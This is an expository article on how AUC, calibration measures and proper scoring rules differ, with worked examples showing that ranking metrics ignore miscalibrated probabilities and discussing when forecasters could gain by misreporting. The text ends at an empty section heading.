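# Whether AUC and Other Ranking Metrics Can Reward Miscalibrated Probabilities

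## What do AUC, calibration and proper scoring rules measure?

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC) is one of the most common measures of how well a binary classifier works. A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as malignant and benign tumours. By convention, the class people are looking for is called positive. AUC depends only on how the classifier orders the cases from least to most likely positive. Many classifiers also give each case a probability, and these probabilities can all be wrong even if they put the cases in perfect order.

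Statisticians use calibration checks and proper scoring rules to judge the probabilities themselves. Calibration checks compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies. Proper scoring rules, the best known of which are the Brier score and log loss, score each forecast against the outcome so that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. An evaluator who looks only at AUC may reward miscalibrated probabilities. Whether that happens depends on the situation and, to a surprising degree, on what "rewarding" means.

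### Thresholds and the ROC curve

A score is any number a classifier outputs, where higher means more likely positive. It need not be a probability. To turn scores into decisions, someone picks a threshold and flags every case that scores above it. The confusion matrix counts the four possible outcomes: true positives (positive cases flagged), false positives (negative cases flagged), false negatives (positive cases missed) and true negatives (negative cases left alone). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases flagged.

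Take thirty cases in three groups of ten. Each case in the top group has a 0.9 chance of being positive, each in the middle group 0.5, and each in the bottom group 0.1. A forecaster knows these chances and reports them honestly. Suppose the outcomes fall exactly in line, with nine, five and one positives. That makes fifteen positive and fifteen negative cases, so the prevalence, the share of cases that are positive, is 0.5. Only four different decisions are possible:

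| Threshold | Groups flagged | True positives | False positives | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| between 0.5 and 0.9 | top | 9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| between 0.1 and 0.5 | top and middle | 14 | 6 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| below 0.1 | all | 15 | 15 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of TPR and FPR that one threshold produces. Lowering the threshold flags more cases, so each rate either rises or stays the same. The ROC curve plots these points, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical, and joins them with straight lines. The area under this curve is the sum of three strips, 0.020 + 0.256 + 0.580 = 0.856.

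The same number has a more intuitive reading. Pick one positive and one negative case at random. AUC is the chance that the positive case has the higher score, with a tie counting half. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write it as a sum over all such pairs:

AUC = (1 / n₁n₀) × Σ [1 if sᵢ > sⱼ, ½ if sᵢ = sⱼ, 0 otherwise]

where i runs over the n₁ positive cases, j over the n₀ negative ones, and s is the score. The sum is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, an old device for testing whether one group of values tends to exceed another, and AUC is that count divided by the number of positive-negative pairs.

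In the example there are 15 × 15 = 225 pairs of a positive and a negative case. The nine positives in the top group score higher than the fourteen negatives in the two lower groups, which gives 126 pairs. The five positives in the middle group score higher than the nine negatives in the bottom group, which gives another 45. The 9 × 1 + 5 × 5 + 1 × 9 = 43 pairs within groups are ties, and each counts as half, which adds 21.5. In the remaining 11 pairs the negative case scores higher, so they count as 0. The total is 192.5, so the AUC is 192.5 / 225 = 0.856. A classifier that separates the two classes completely has an AUC of 1, and one whose scores carry no information has an AUC of 0.5.

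In an actual draw of thirty cases, the top group might contain eight positives or ten, and the AUC would change accordingly. The value computed on one finite set of cases is the empirical AUC. The population AUC is the same pairwise probability for cases drawn from the whole distribution, which in this example is 0.856. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, strictly distinguishes the two. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the empirical AUC equals the population AUC on average, excluding draws in which all the outcomes are the same and AUC is undefined. The situation is different for a forecaster who faces one particular set of cases, whose outcomes may be dependent on one another, and much of the conflict between maximizing AUC and reporting honest probabilities arises there.

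### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p it reports, a fraction p of the cases given that probability turn out positive. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | report = p) = p, where Y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. A reliability diagram plots the observed fraction of positives against the reported probability, so a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The honest forecaster's three points are (0.1, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9).

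Calibration is easy to achieve without discrimination, the ability to separate positive from negative cases. Someone who knows only the prevalence and predicts 0.5 for all thirty cases is calibrated too, since half of the cases are positive. That forecast has an AUC of 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

The opposite combination, good discrimination with poor calibration, is common in practice. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) apply 32 performance measures to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX discriminated well, with an AUC of 0.91 in data from 894 women. But there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted, and the reliability curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so the estimated risk was too low for most patients.

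The usual one-number summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, ECE. It groups cases by their stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed share of positives in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |ȳ_b − p̄_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in group b, ȳ_b is their share of positives, and p̄_b is their mean stated probability. Every gap is zero for the honest reports. If the forecaster had said 0.8 instead of 0.9 for the top group, its gap would be 0.1, and since that group holds a third of the cases, ECE would be 0.033.

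Machine-learning papers often define calibration slightly differently. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compares a network's confidence in the label it chose with how often that label is correct, so about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. In a two-class problem, a case with a 0.1 probability of being positive counts as a negative prediction with confidence 0.9. The paper reports that an older 5-layer network was well calibrated by this measure, while a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate but had confidence far above its accuracy.

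When a model gives nearly every case a different probability, the analyst has to sort the probabilities into bins to calculate ECE, and the result can change with the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, quote a review warning that this freedom lets an analyst "fudge results", on purpose or not. They prefer to let an algorithm choose the bins, requiring only that the estimated frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. No choice of bins fully solves the problem, because nobody can estimate ECE with guaranteed accuracy without making assumptions about the data, as Chatterjee and Barber (2026) note in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*.

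ECE can even favour dishonest forecasts. If chance decides the outcomes of the thirty cases, the observed frequencies in the honest forecaster's three groups will differ a little from 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, giving an expected ECE of about 0.09. A forecaster who knows these probabilities but reports 0.5 for every case has an expected ECE of about 0.05, because more of the random variation cancels out when all thirty cases are in one group. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, describe a more extreme example, in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Honest reports are then all different, so each case is alone in its group and the observed frequency there can only be 0 or 1. The measured ECE is therefore at least 1/3, however many cases there are. In a large sample, reporting 0.5 every time brings the ECE close to zero, and so does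 reporting slightly more than 0.5 every time, even though those reports are not calibrated.

Hartline and colleagues found that every calibration measure then known could reward misreporting, so replacing AUC with ECE does not by itself remove the incentive to misreport. They built a measure that does remove it when the forecaster reports on all cases at once. The measure splits the range from 0 to 1 at a random point, squares the difference between the summed predictions and the summed outcomes on each side, and averages over all possible splits. For forecasts made one after another, with each outcome revealed before the next forecast, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure can be exactly truthful and still reliably distinguish calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones.

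### The Brier score, log loss and propriety

The Brier score and log loss compare each stated probability p directly with its outcome y, which is 1 or 0. Lower scores are better.

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss = −(1/n) × Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

With the honest reports, nine cases in the top group each have a squared error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and one has 0.9² = 0.81, an average of 0.09. Every case in the middle group has a squared error of 0.25, and the bottom group also averages 0.09. The Brier score is therefore (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.143. For log loss, nine cases in the top group each have a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and one has −ln 0.1 = 2.303, an average of 0.325. The middle group averages ln 2 = 0.693 and the bottom group 0.325, so the mean is 0.448. The forecaster who says 0.5 for everything is just as well calibrated but does worse on both measures,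 with a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693, because both respond to discrimination as well as to calibration.

What makes them special is propriety. A scoring rule is a formula that marks a probability forecast once the outcome is in. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it, a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected mark by reporting the probability they actually believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let q be the true probability of a positive outcome and p the report. The expected score is

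q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the term q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so only reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected score. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, points out that an error of ε adds ε² to the expected score whatever the true probability, so small errors add very little. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.9 for the top group adds 0.01 to that group's score and raises the overall Brier score only from 0.143 to 0.147.

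Log loss is also strictly proper. Its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and the derivative with respect to p, (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The same change from 0.9 to 0.8 raises log loss from 0.448 to 0.460. The Brier score of a single forecast can never exceed 1, but log loss is infinite when a forecaster gives probability zero to something that then happens, and one such forecast makes the average infinite too.

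The choice of proper scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher. Dimitriadis and colleagues evaluated day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its log loss was infinite, while Trinity's was 0.587. Both measures are strictly proper, which means that the true probabilities have a better expected score than any others. This doesn't determine which of two imperfect forecasters is better, because that depends on which errors matter most.

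A low Brier score does not show that a model is calibrated. In Hoessly's simulations, predictions that added 0.1 to every true risk had a median score of 0.064 in a population where most risks were near 0 or 1, while predictions equal to the true risks scored 0.168 in a population with more moderate risks. The Brier score depends heavily on how predictable the cases are, so comparing models' scores makes sense only when the models are tested on the same cases.

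Some measures are proper but not strictly proper. The misclassification rate at a threshold of 0.5 is an example. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 can report 0.6 and expect the same score, because both are above the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues call such measures "semi-proper" and include AUC among them. According to them, the correct probabilities achieve the best expected AUC, but so do many incorrect ones. This is true when the cases are independent, but not in general.

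### Three senses of "reward"

Whether AUC can reward miscalibrated probabilities has a different answer for each of three things the question might mean.

To say that AUC rewards miscalibrated probabilities may mean only that miscalibration doesn't lower the AUC. In that sense AUC always rewards them, since it stays the same under any change to the probabilities that keeps their order. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX probability by 100, so that even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery. The AUC would still be 0.91, the same as for the original probabilities, so this is tolerance of miscalibration more than reward.

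An evaluator who picks the model with the higher AUC sometimes picks a miscalibrated model over a calibrated one. Among the solar flare forecasts, the Korean agency's were well calibrated but discriminated poorly, while Trinity's were miscalibrated but discriminated better. Trinity's ROC curve lies above the Korean agency's, so Trinity has the higher AUC, although the Korean agency has the better Brier score. Whether choosing Trinity is a mistake depends on how the forecasts will be used. It may be the right choice for someone who only needs a ranked list or can correct the probabilities afterwards, but it may serve someone badly if they will act on the probabilities as they stand. In either case, the higher AUC comes from the better ordering, not from the miscalibration.

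In the strongest sense, AUC rewards miscalibrated probabilities if forecasters can strictly raise their own expected AUC by reporting probabilities they do not believe. A strictly proper scoring rule makes such a gain impossible. Under AUC, stretching or shrinking the probabilities without changing their order has no effect, so any gain has to come from reporting a false order. Byrne proves that no such gain exists when the outcomes are independent of one another, or when the forecaster knows in advance how many cases will be positive. Without these conditions, a false order can have a higher expected AUC than the true one, as Byrne shows with a set of four cases whose outcomes depend on one another. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, likewise conclude that AUC "need not be proper". AUC therefore usually does not reward miscalibrated probabilities in this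 sense, and the exceptions depend on how the forecaster believes the outcomes are related.

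## Why does AUC not notice miscalibrated probabilities?

AUC does not detect most miscalibration because it depends only on which score in each pair is higher, not on the size of the gap. Replacing every score with a different number does not change AUC as long as each comparison has the same result, even if the old scores were accurate probabilities and the new ones are badly miscalibrated.

The proof is short. Let g be a strictly increasing function, so that a larger input always gives a larger output. Then for any positive case i and negative case j,

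sᵢ > sⱼ exactly when g(sᵢ) > g(sⱼ)

sᵢ = sⱼ exactly when g(sᵢ) = g(sⱼ)

Each pair therefore contributes the same 1, ½ or 0 as before, and the number of pairs hasn't changed, so AUC is the same. The whole ROC curve is also the same, because a threshold of g(t) on the new scores flags exactly the cases that a threshold of t flagged on the old ones. However, a threshold kept at 0.5 may now flag everyone or no one.

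Other ranking metrics are blind for the same reason. Precision among the top k is the share of positives among the k highest-scoring cases, and g doesn't change which cases those are. Average precision goes down the ranking and averages the precision at each distinct score, weighted by the gain in recall (another name for TPR) at that point:

AP = Σ (R_m − R_{m−1}) × P_m

where P_m and R_m are precision and recall when everything down to the m-th highest score is flagged. In the example of thirty cases from the previous section, AP is 0.600 × 0.9 + 0.333 × 0.7 + 0.067 × 0.5 = 0.807, and only the order of the three groups enters the calculation. The concordance index, or C-index, does the job of AUC in survival analysis, where the outcome is the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the subject who had the event first also had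 the higher predicted risk, so it too depends only on order.

### A distorted forecaster can beat a calibrated one

Suppose the forecaster in that example divides its honest reports of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 by ten, giving 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01. The AUC is still 0.856. In the top group, the nine positives each have a squared error of 0.91² = 0.828 and the one negative has 0.09² = 0.008, an average of 0.746. The other two groups average 0.453 and 0.098, so the Brier score is 0.432.

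Suppose a rival cannot tell the top group from the middle one. These two groups together contain 14 positives among 20 cases, so the rival reports 0.7 for both, and 0.1 for the bottom group. These reports are perfectly calibrated, but 93 of the 225 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (126 + 46.5) / 225 = 0.767.

| Reports for the top, middle and bottom groups | Calibrated? | AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
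|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 (honest) | yes | 0.856 | 0.143 | 0.448 |
| 0.09, 0.05, 0.01 (divided by ten) | no | 0.856 | 0.432 | 1.390 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 (coarser rival) | yes | 0.767 | 0.170 | 0.516 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (constant) | yes | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

An evaluator using AUC picks the distorted forecaster over the rival, while one using the Brier score or log loss picks the rival and would even prefer a constant forecast of 0.5 to the distorted reports. AUC therefore rewards miscalibration in the second sense, by leading the evaluator to choose a miscalibrated model over a calibrated one.

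Which forecaster is better depends on how the doctor uses the reports. If the doctor treats everyone whose stated risk is above 0.2, the distorted reports lead to no treatment, so all fifteen positives go untreated, while the rival's reports lead to treatment for twenty people, fourteen of them positive. If the doctor can treat only ten people and chooses those with the highest stated risk, nine of the ten chosen using the distorted reports are positive. The rival's top twenty people are tied, so ten drawn at random from them would include seven positives on average.

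The distortion did not raise AUC here, since the honest reports have the same AUC. Miscalibration affects AUC only when it is large enough to change the order of the cases. If the forecaster reports 0.6 for the top group instead of 0.9, AUC stays at 0.856, because 0.6 is still above the middle group's 0.5. If it reports 0.4, the top group drops below the middle one and AUC falls to 0.678.

### How far apart ranking and probability quality can be

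Baygin and colleagues isolate the effect in a larger synthetic test. They gave each of 5,000 cases a logit z, the log of the odds, and drew its outcome with the corresponding probability. They then produced three sets of reported probabilities by multiplying every logit by 0.5, 1 or 2 and converting the results back to probabilities. Halving the logits makes the reported probabilities underconfident by pulling them towards 0.5, while doubling the logits makes them overconfident by pushing them towards 0 and 1.

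| Logits multiplied by | AUC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Brier score | Log loss | ECE (10 bins) | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.825 | 0.769 | 0.170 | 0.519 | 0.106 | 2.08 |
| 1 | 0.825 | 0.769 | 0.157 | 0.477 | 0.013 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.825 | 0.769 | 0.168 | 0.547 | 0.094 | 0.52 |

Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 doesn't change either, since a positive logit stays positive. The calibration slope comes from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the reported logits. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 indicates overconfidence. Of the two proper scoring rules, the Brier score penalizes the underconfident reports slightly more, while log loss penalizes the overconfident ones clearly more. The scenario isolates the mechanism, but it can't show how common or how large such distortions are in practice, because its designers chose the numbers 0.5 and 2.

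Survival analysis papers often report only a ranking metric. Da Silva and Alvares (2026), in *The C-index illusion*, cite a survey of 92 papers from 2023 to 2025, the overwhelming majority of which reported only one such metric, the C-index. They then refitted three published sets of models, which predict hard-drive failures, defaults on peer-to-peer loans, and users abandoning question-and-answer sites. None of the three original papers reported a calibration measure or a proper scoring rule.

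The hard-drive model had a C-index of 0.9595 (the original paper reported 0.958), which is close to a perfect ranking. Its probabilities were too low at all three dates the audit examined:

| Months | Mean predicted risk of failure | Observed share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| 24 | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| 36 | 12.4% | 14.6% |

A company that used these predictions to order first-year replacements would buy over a quarter too few. The audit also included a formal test called D-Calibration. If a model's survival curves are right, the survival probabilities it predicted for the moments when the drives actually failed should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test counts how many fall into each tenth of that range. It rejected calibration for the hard-drive model, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹³⁶, and for all six other refitted models.

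The p-values reflect the size of the samples more than the size of the errors, which averaged between 0.9 and 3.3 percentage points across the seven models. The hard-drive result comes from the same drives that the model was fitted to, because a refit on training data alone failed to converge, so it doesn't measure the error on new drives. D-Calibration also assumes that drives leaving the study early were as likely to fail as the rest. The comparison in the table depends less on this assumption, because no drive left observation before month 36.

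On the loan data, the C-index may have led to the wrong choice of model. A standard regression model had the better C-index (0.656 against 0.650), but a boosted version had the better Brier score averaged over time (0.481 against 0.547). With only two models to compare, this reversal could not be distinguished from chance. On the other two datasets, the C-index and the Brier score ranked the models in the same order. The audit is therefore good evidence that a model with a high C-index can give wrong probabilities, but weak evidence that the C-index often leads people to pick the wrong model.

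A method can also produce better probabilities while ranking cases less well. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a tracker that estimates how likely a language model's final answer to a mathematics problem is to be correct. The tracker starts from an initial probability and updates it at each step as the model writes out its reasoning. When it had only a single numerical signal, such as the model's uncertainty about its next words, its Brier score was better than a moving average's in all nine combinations of model and problem set tested, by between 0.010 and 0.182. But its AUC was worse than that of the best standard alternative in eight of the nine. The two metrics differed most on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, where the tracker's Brier score was better by 0.182 and its AUC was worse by 0.107.

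The study compared the tracker with one simple method on Brier score but with the best of several methods on AUC, which exaggerates the contrast between the two results. The study still supports the modest claim that an evaluator who saw only the AUC results would have missed a real improvement in the probabilities.

### Recalibration that does change AUC

Recalibration passes a model's scores through a function, fitted on labelled cases, that turns them into better probabilities. Platt scaling, a common method, fits an S-shaped logistic curve with two parameters. If the curve slopes upwards, it is strictly increasing, so AUC stays exactly the same. Two exceptions to this occur in ordinary practice.

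First, recalibration can change AUC by creating ties. Isotonic regression finds the function that best fits the observed frequencies without ever decreasing. That function can have flat stretches, and every case on a flat stretch gets the same probability. For example, suppose forty cases are in four groups of ten, with 9, 4, 6 and 1 positives from the highest-scoring group to the lowest. The second group scores higher than the third but has fewer positives, so isotonic regression gives both a probability of 0.5. AUC rises from 0.775 to 0.800 because the two groups were in the wrong order, and a tie lowers AUC less than a wrong order does.

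*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, a 2023 paper, proves the general rule that the ROC curve after isotonic regression is the convex hull of the original one, with straight lines replacing every dent in the curve. AUC can therefore only rise or stay the same on the cases used for fitting, but it can fall on new cases. Suppose the dip in the example was due to chance, and the four groups in fresh data contain 9, 6, 4 and 1 positives. The original scores have an AUC of 0.825 on these cases, while the recalibrated scores have an AUC of only 0.800 because the merger removed a real distinction.

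Rounding can also create ties. A computer will round the logistic function of 40 and of 50 to exactly 1, so two quite different scores become equal. In problems with more than two classes, software often rescales each case's calibrated scores to add up to one. *Beyond ECE* (2026) points out that a case's score for one class then depends on its scores for all the others, which can change the AUC for that class noticeably more than the ties alone would.

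The second exception is recalibration done separately by group. Imagine two clinics that use the same test, which gives half the patients in each clinic a high score and half a low one. Each clinic has twenty patients:

| | Positives among 10 high scores | Positives among 10 low scores | AUC within the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 9 | 5 | 0.738 |
| Clinic B | 5 | 1 | 0.738 |

With all forty patients pooled, the AUC of the raw scores is 0.70. Recalibrating each clinic separately changes the reports to 0.9 and 0.5 in clinic A and to 0.5 and 0.1 in clinic B. The ranking within each clinic doesn't change, so both still have an AUC of 0.738, but the pooled AUC rises to 0.80. With the raw scores, high-scoring patients in clinic B ranked above low-scoring patients in clinic A, although both groups had the same risk. High scorers in the two clinics were also tied, although their risks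 were 0.9 in clinic A and 0.5 in clinic B.

So miscalibration that differs between groups does affect AUC, because a pooled AUC compares positives in one group with negatives in another. In *Heterogeneous Calibration*, Durfee, Gupta and Basu (2022) prove that perfectly calibrating each part of a partitioned dataset gives the best possible AUC for that partition. Their method for improving neural network scores uses decision trees to find suitable parts. The gain in AUC comes from information that the raw scores did not take into account, which in the example is the patient's clinic.

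Group-wise adjustments can also destroy information. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, analysed 11,019 answers that a language model gave on four question-answering tasks, along with 35 methods for estimating its uncertainty about each answer. In 66 comparisons on their confirmation data, one method had the higher AUC on every task but the lower AUC for some mix of the four. When they adjusted each method's scores to have the same distribution on every task, all 66 reversals disappeared. But the adjusted scores no longer reflected which task had more errors. The same adjustment to the two clinics' calibrated reports would undo the recalibration and bring the pooled AUC back down to 0.70.

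An AUC computed before recalibration may therefore not apply afterwards. The AUC stays the same if recalibration applied one strictly increasing function to all the cases, and approximately the same if the function was increasing except for short flat stretches. If each group had its own function, the earlier AUC may not apply at all.

### Can the probabilities be repaired afterwards?

There is a good argument for ignoring calibration when comparing raw scores, which is that dividing every probability by ten is easy to undo, while bad ranking is hard to fix. Multiplying the distorted reports by ten restores the honest ones and returns the Brier score to 0.143. The rival reports the same number for the top and middle groups, and since no function of its reports can separate them, its score can't be improved beyond 0.170. The evaluator who chose by AUC therefore ends up with the better probabilities,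 as long as someone multiplies them by ten.

Finding the right multiplier takes little data, because it is only one number. The distorted reports for the thirty cases add up to 1.5. If fifteen of the cases turn out positive, the estimated multiplier is 15 / 1.5 = 10. If only twelve turn out positive by chance, the estimate is 8 and the repaired reports are 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08. These are too low, but their expected Brier score on new cases of the same kind is 0.158, still better than the rival's. In the scenario with multiplied logits, the calibration slope estimates the correcting factor. The slope for the overconfident reports is 0.52, close to the one half that would undo the doubling.

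*proxymate* (2026), a paper on diagnosing unreliable substitute measurements, states that if a score ranks cases badly, strictly monotone recalibration cannot help, and the analyst needs a different model or new inputs. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues improved their tracker's ranking by giving it new evidence, such as phrases in which the model corrects itself or checks its work. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, text markers of this kind raised AUC by 0.110 over the best standard alternative.

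In *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, Manokhin (2026) argues that discrimination is "the hard part" and calibration is "the fixable part." The study tested 21 classifiers on 30 prediction tasks, each split into five test folds. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, ranked cases well but failed a calibration test in 96.7% of the folds. Recalibrating it with Venn–Abers, a method that builds on isotonic regression, reduced its log loss by 12.6% on average and its AUC by only 0.6%. The results also show the risk of choosing a classifier by calibration alone, since the best-calibrated of the 21 was a baseline that gives every case the base rate, and it came last on AUC.

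*CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of models that turn medical images into numerical features, reports similar results. Recalibration reduced ECE by 54% to 77% across six tests but changed AUC by about 0.001 on average.

Repairing calibration can make a model's probabilities worse. CatBoost, another tree-based method, was already fairly well calibrated in Manokhin's data, and Venn–Abers made its log loss 2.1% worse. It improved log loss in only 24% of the folds. Fitting a repair adds some noise, which outweighs the benefit when there is little miscalibration to fix. The study fitted its repairs on the training folds, and fitting them on a separate set of labelled cases might have given better results.

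The argument is strongest for scores that were never meant as probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp et al., 2026) compares two ways of measuring how sure a language model is of its answer. One asks the model for a number from 1 to 100. The other asks the question several times and counts how often the most common answer comes up. The paper uses AUC rather than ECE or the Brier score because models often misjudge the scale when they state their confidence, and because agreement among a few answers can take only a few values. With two answers, for instance, it is either 0.5 or 1. Neither problem is much evidence of whether the signal is useful, and a Brier score would combine errors of scale and the signal's usefulness in one number.

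Across three models and 17 tasks, averaging stated confidence with the agreement signal worked much better than using either alone. In mathematics, stated confidence from a single answer had an AUC of 0.713, while the average of both signals from two answers had 0.842. This comparison is a sound basis for choosing a signal, but AUC isn't entirely neutral between the two. It ignores each signal's scale but penalizes the agreement signal for its many ties. Scale also matters once the signals are averaged, because stretching one of them changes the order of the averages. When the weights were varied, AUC stayed almost the same for any mixture that kept a reasonable share of both signals.

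Their results tables give AUC and accuracy but no recalibrated probabilities. A developer deciding which answers to send to a human can use labelled examples to set a threshold directly on the better signal. But a developer who shows users "80% confident" needs to know how often such answers are correct, which an AUC of 0.842 doesn't measure.

The first condition for the defence is that someone actually carries out the repair. The ease of a repair is no defence if users receive the uncorrected risks. Doctors would read the ovarian tumour model's risks as they stood, and a high AUC does not correct them. The three survival papers also published models meant to predict risk over time, without checking whether those risks were calibrated.

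The second condition is that the labelled data used for the repair resemble the cases the model will be used on. *CRS-Bench* also tested its models on artificially degraded images. On retinal photographs, one model's ECE rose by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case. Two other models still ranked pictures of skin lesions well, but their ECE rose by about 0.1. Across 43 combinations of model and dataset, the loss of discrimination and the loss of calibration correlated at only 0.63. A model can therefore keep its AUC under new conditions while its probabilities become miscalibrated, so a stable AUC does not show that an old repair still works.

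Sometimes there are no labels from the new conditions. Banks face this when they apply a model of loan defaults to current borrowers, because they don't yet know who will default. They may have an estimate of the overall default rate and want to adjust the probabilities to match it. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, shows that this problem has no unique solution without further assumptions about how the population has changed. For example, if we know only that half of the thirty cases are positive, reports of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 fit, but so do 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Both sets have the right average and the same order, so both have an AUC of 0.856, and only outcomes from the new population can show which is right.

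## Can a forecaster raise expected AUC by reporting false probabilities?

False probabilities that keep the cases in the same order leave AUC unchanged, so a forecaster can gain only by reporting a false order, in which a less likely case is tied with or ranked above a more likely one. A false order always lowers expected AUC when the outcomes are independent of one another, but can raise it when they are dependent.

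### Why honesty is best when outcomes are independent

Suppose cases come from a fixed distribution, and let η(x) be the true probability that a case with features x is positive. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008) prove in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* that no ranking has a higher ROC curve at any point than the ranking by η.

The proof shows which cases to flag to get the highest true positive rate at a given false positive rate. Flagging a case with a 0.9 chance of being positive adds 0.9 expected true positives and 0.1 expected false positives, a ratio of 9 to 1. For a case with a 0.5 chance, the ratio is 1 to 1. It is best to flag the cases with the highest ratio η/(1 − η) first, and these are also the cases with the highest η. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the most powerful statistical tests.) Ranking by η therefore gives an ROC curve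 at least as high as any other at every false positive rate, so it also gives the highest possible population AUC.

That maximum is usually below 1, because positive and negative cases overlap. In the example of thirty cases it is 0.856, and a forecaster who knows only each case's group cannot exceed it.

A forecaster who faces one particular set of cases will get an empirical AUC, so the question is which order maximizes its expected value. The proof looks at two cases at a time. Let N₁ and N₀ be the numbers of positives and negatives in the set. Each correctly ordered pair adds 1/(N₁N₀) to the AUC, so ranking case i above case j earns, on average,

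b(i, j) = E[1/(N₁N₀), counted only when i is positive and j is negative]

and the opposite order earns b(j, i). Let pᵢ and pⱼ be the true probabilities for the two cases, and let R₁ and R₀ be the numbers of positives and negatives among all the other cases. Whenever one of the pair is positive and the other negative, N₁ = 1 + R₁ and N₀ = 1 + R₀. If the outcomes are independent, the other cases don't depend on which of the two is positive, so

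b(i, j) = pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)K and b(j, i) = pⱼ(1 − pᵢ)K

where K = E[1/((1 + R₁)(1 + R₀))]

b(i, j) − b(j, i) = K(pᵢ − pⱼ)

K is always positive, so the more likely case should be ranked higher. Ranking it lower reduces expected AUC by K(pᵢ − pⱼ), and reporting a tie reduces it by half that amount. The honest order ranks every pair correctly, so no other order can have a higher expected AUC. This proof appears in Byrne (2016), *A note on the use of empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, the published version of the paper introduced earlier, and Prati and Johari give it in much the same form.

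AUC is therefore proper for independent outcomes, but it is never strictly proper, as Prati and Johari note, because other reports that rank the cases in the same order always have the same AUC.

Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, apply Byrne's theorem to the usual setting in machine learning, where the cases are independent draws from one distribution. They split the sampling into two steps, drawing the features of all the cases first and then drawing each outcome separately, using the probability that goes with that case's features. Once the features are fixed, the outcomes are independent, so the theorem applies and the true probabilities maximize the expected AUC.

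SMOTE is a popular method that adds synthetic positive cases to the training data when positives are rare. Elor and Averbuch-Elor tested it and four other balancing methods on 73 datasets. Balancing made the overall log loss worse for all seven types of classifier, but it improved AUC for the five weaker types, including decision trees and simple neural networks. For the two strongest types, XGBoost and CatBoost, it brought no clear gain in AUC. These results don't contradict the theorem, which is about the true probabilities. A weak classifier's probabilities differ from the true ones, so a change that makes them worse can still improve its ranking.

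Independence is a much stronger assumption for a forecaster than for a statistician describing a sample. A statistician can treat patients as independent draws from a population. But if a forecaster doesn't know how common the disease is in that population, the outcomes are dependent for that forecaster, because each positive result suggests that the disease is more common and should raise the forecast for the next patient. Byrne calls independence "extremely unrealistic" as a description of a forecaster's uncertainty, because it would mean that the forecaster could learn nothing about the last outcome from the others.

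### A false order that beats the honest one

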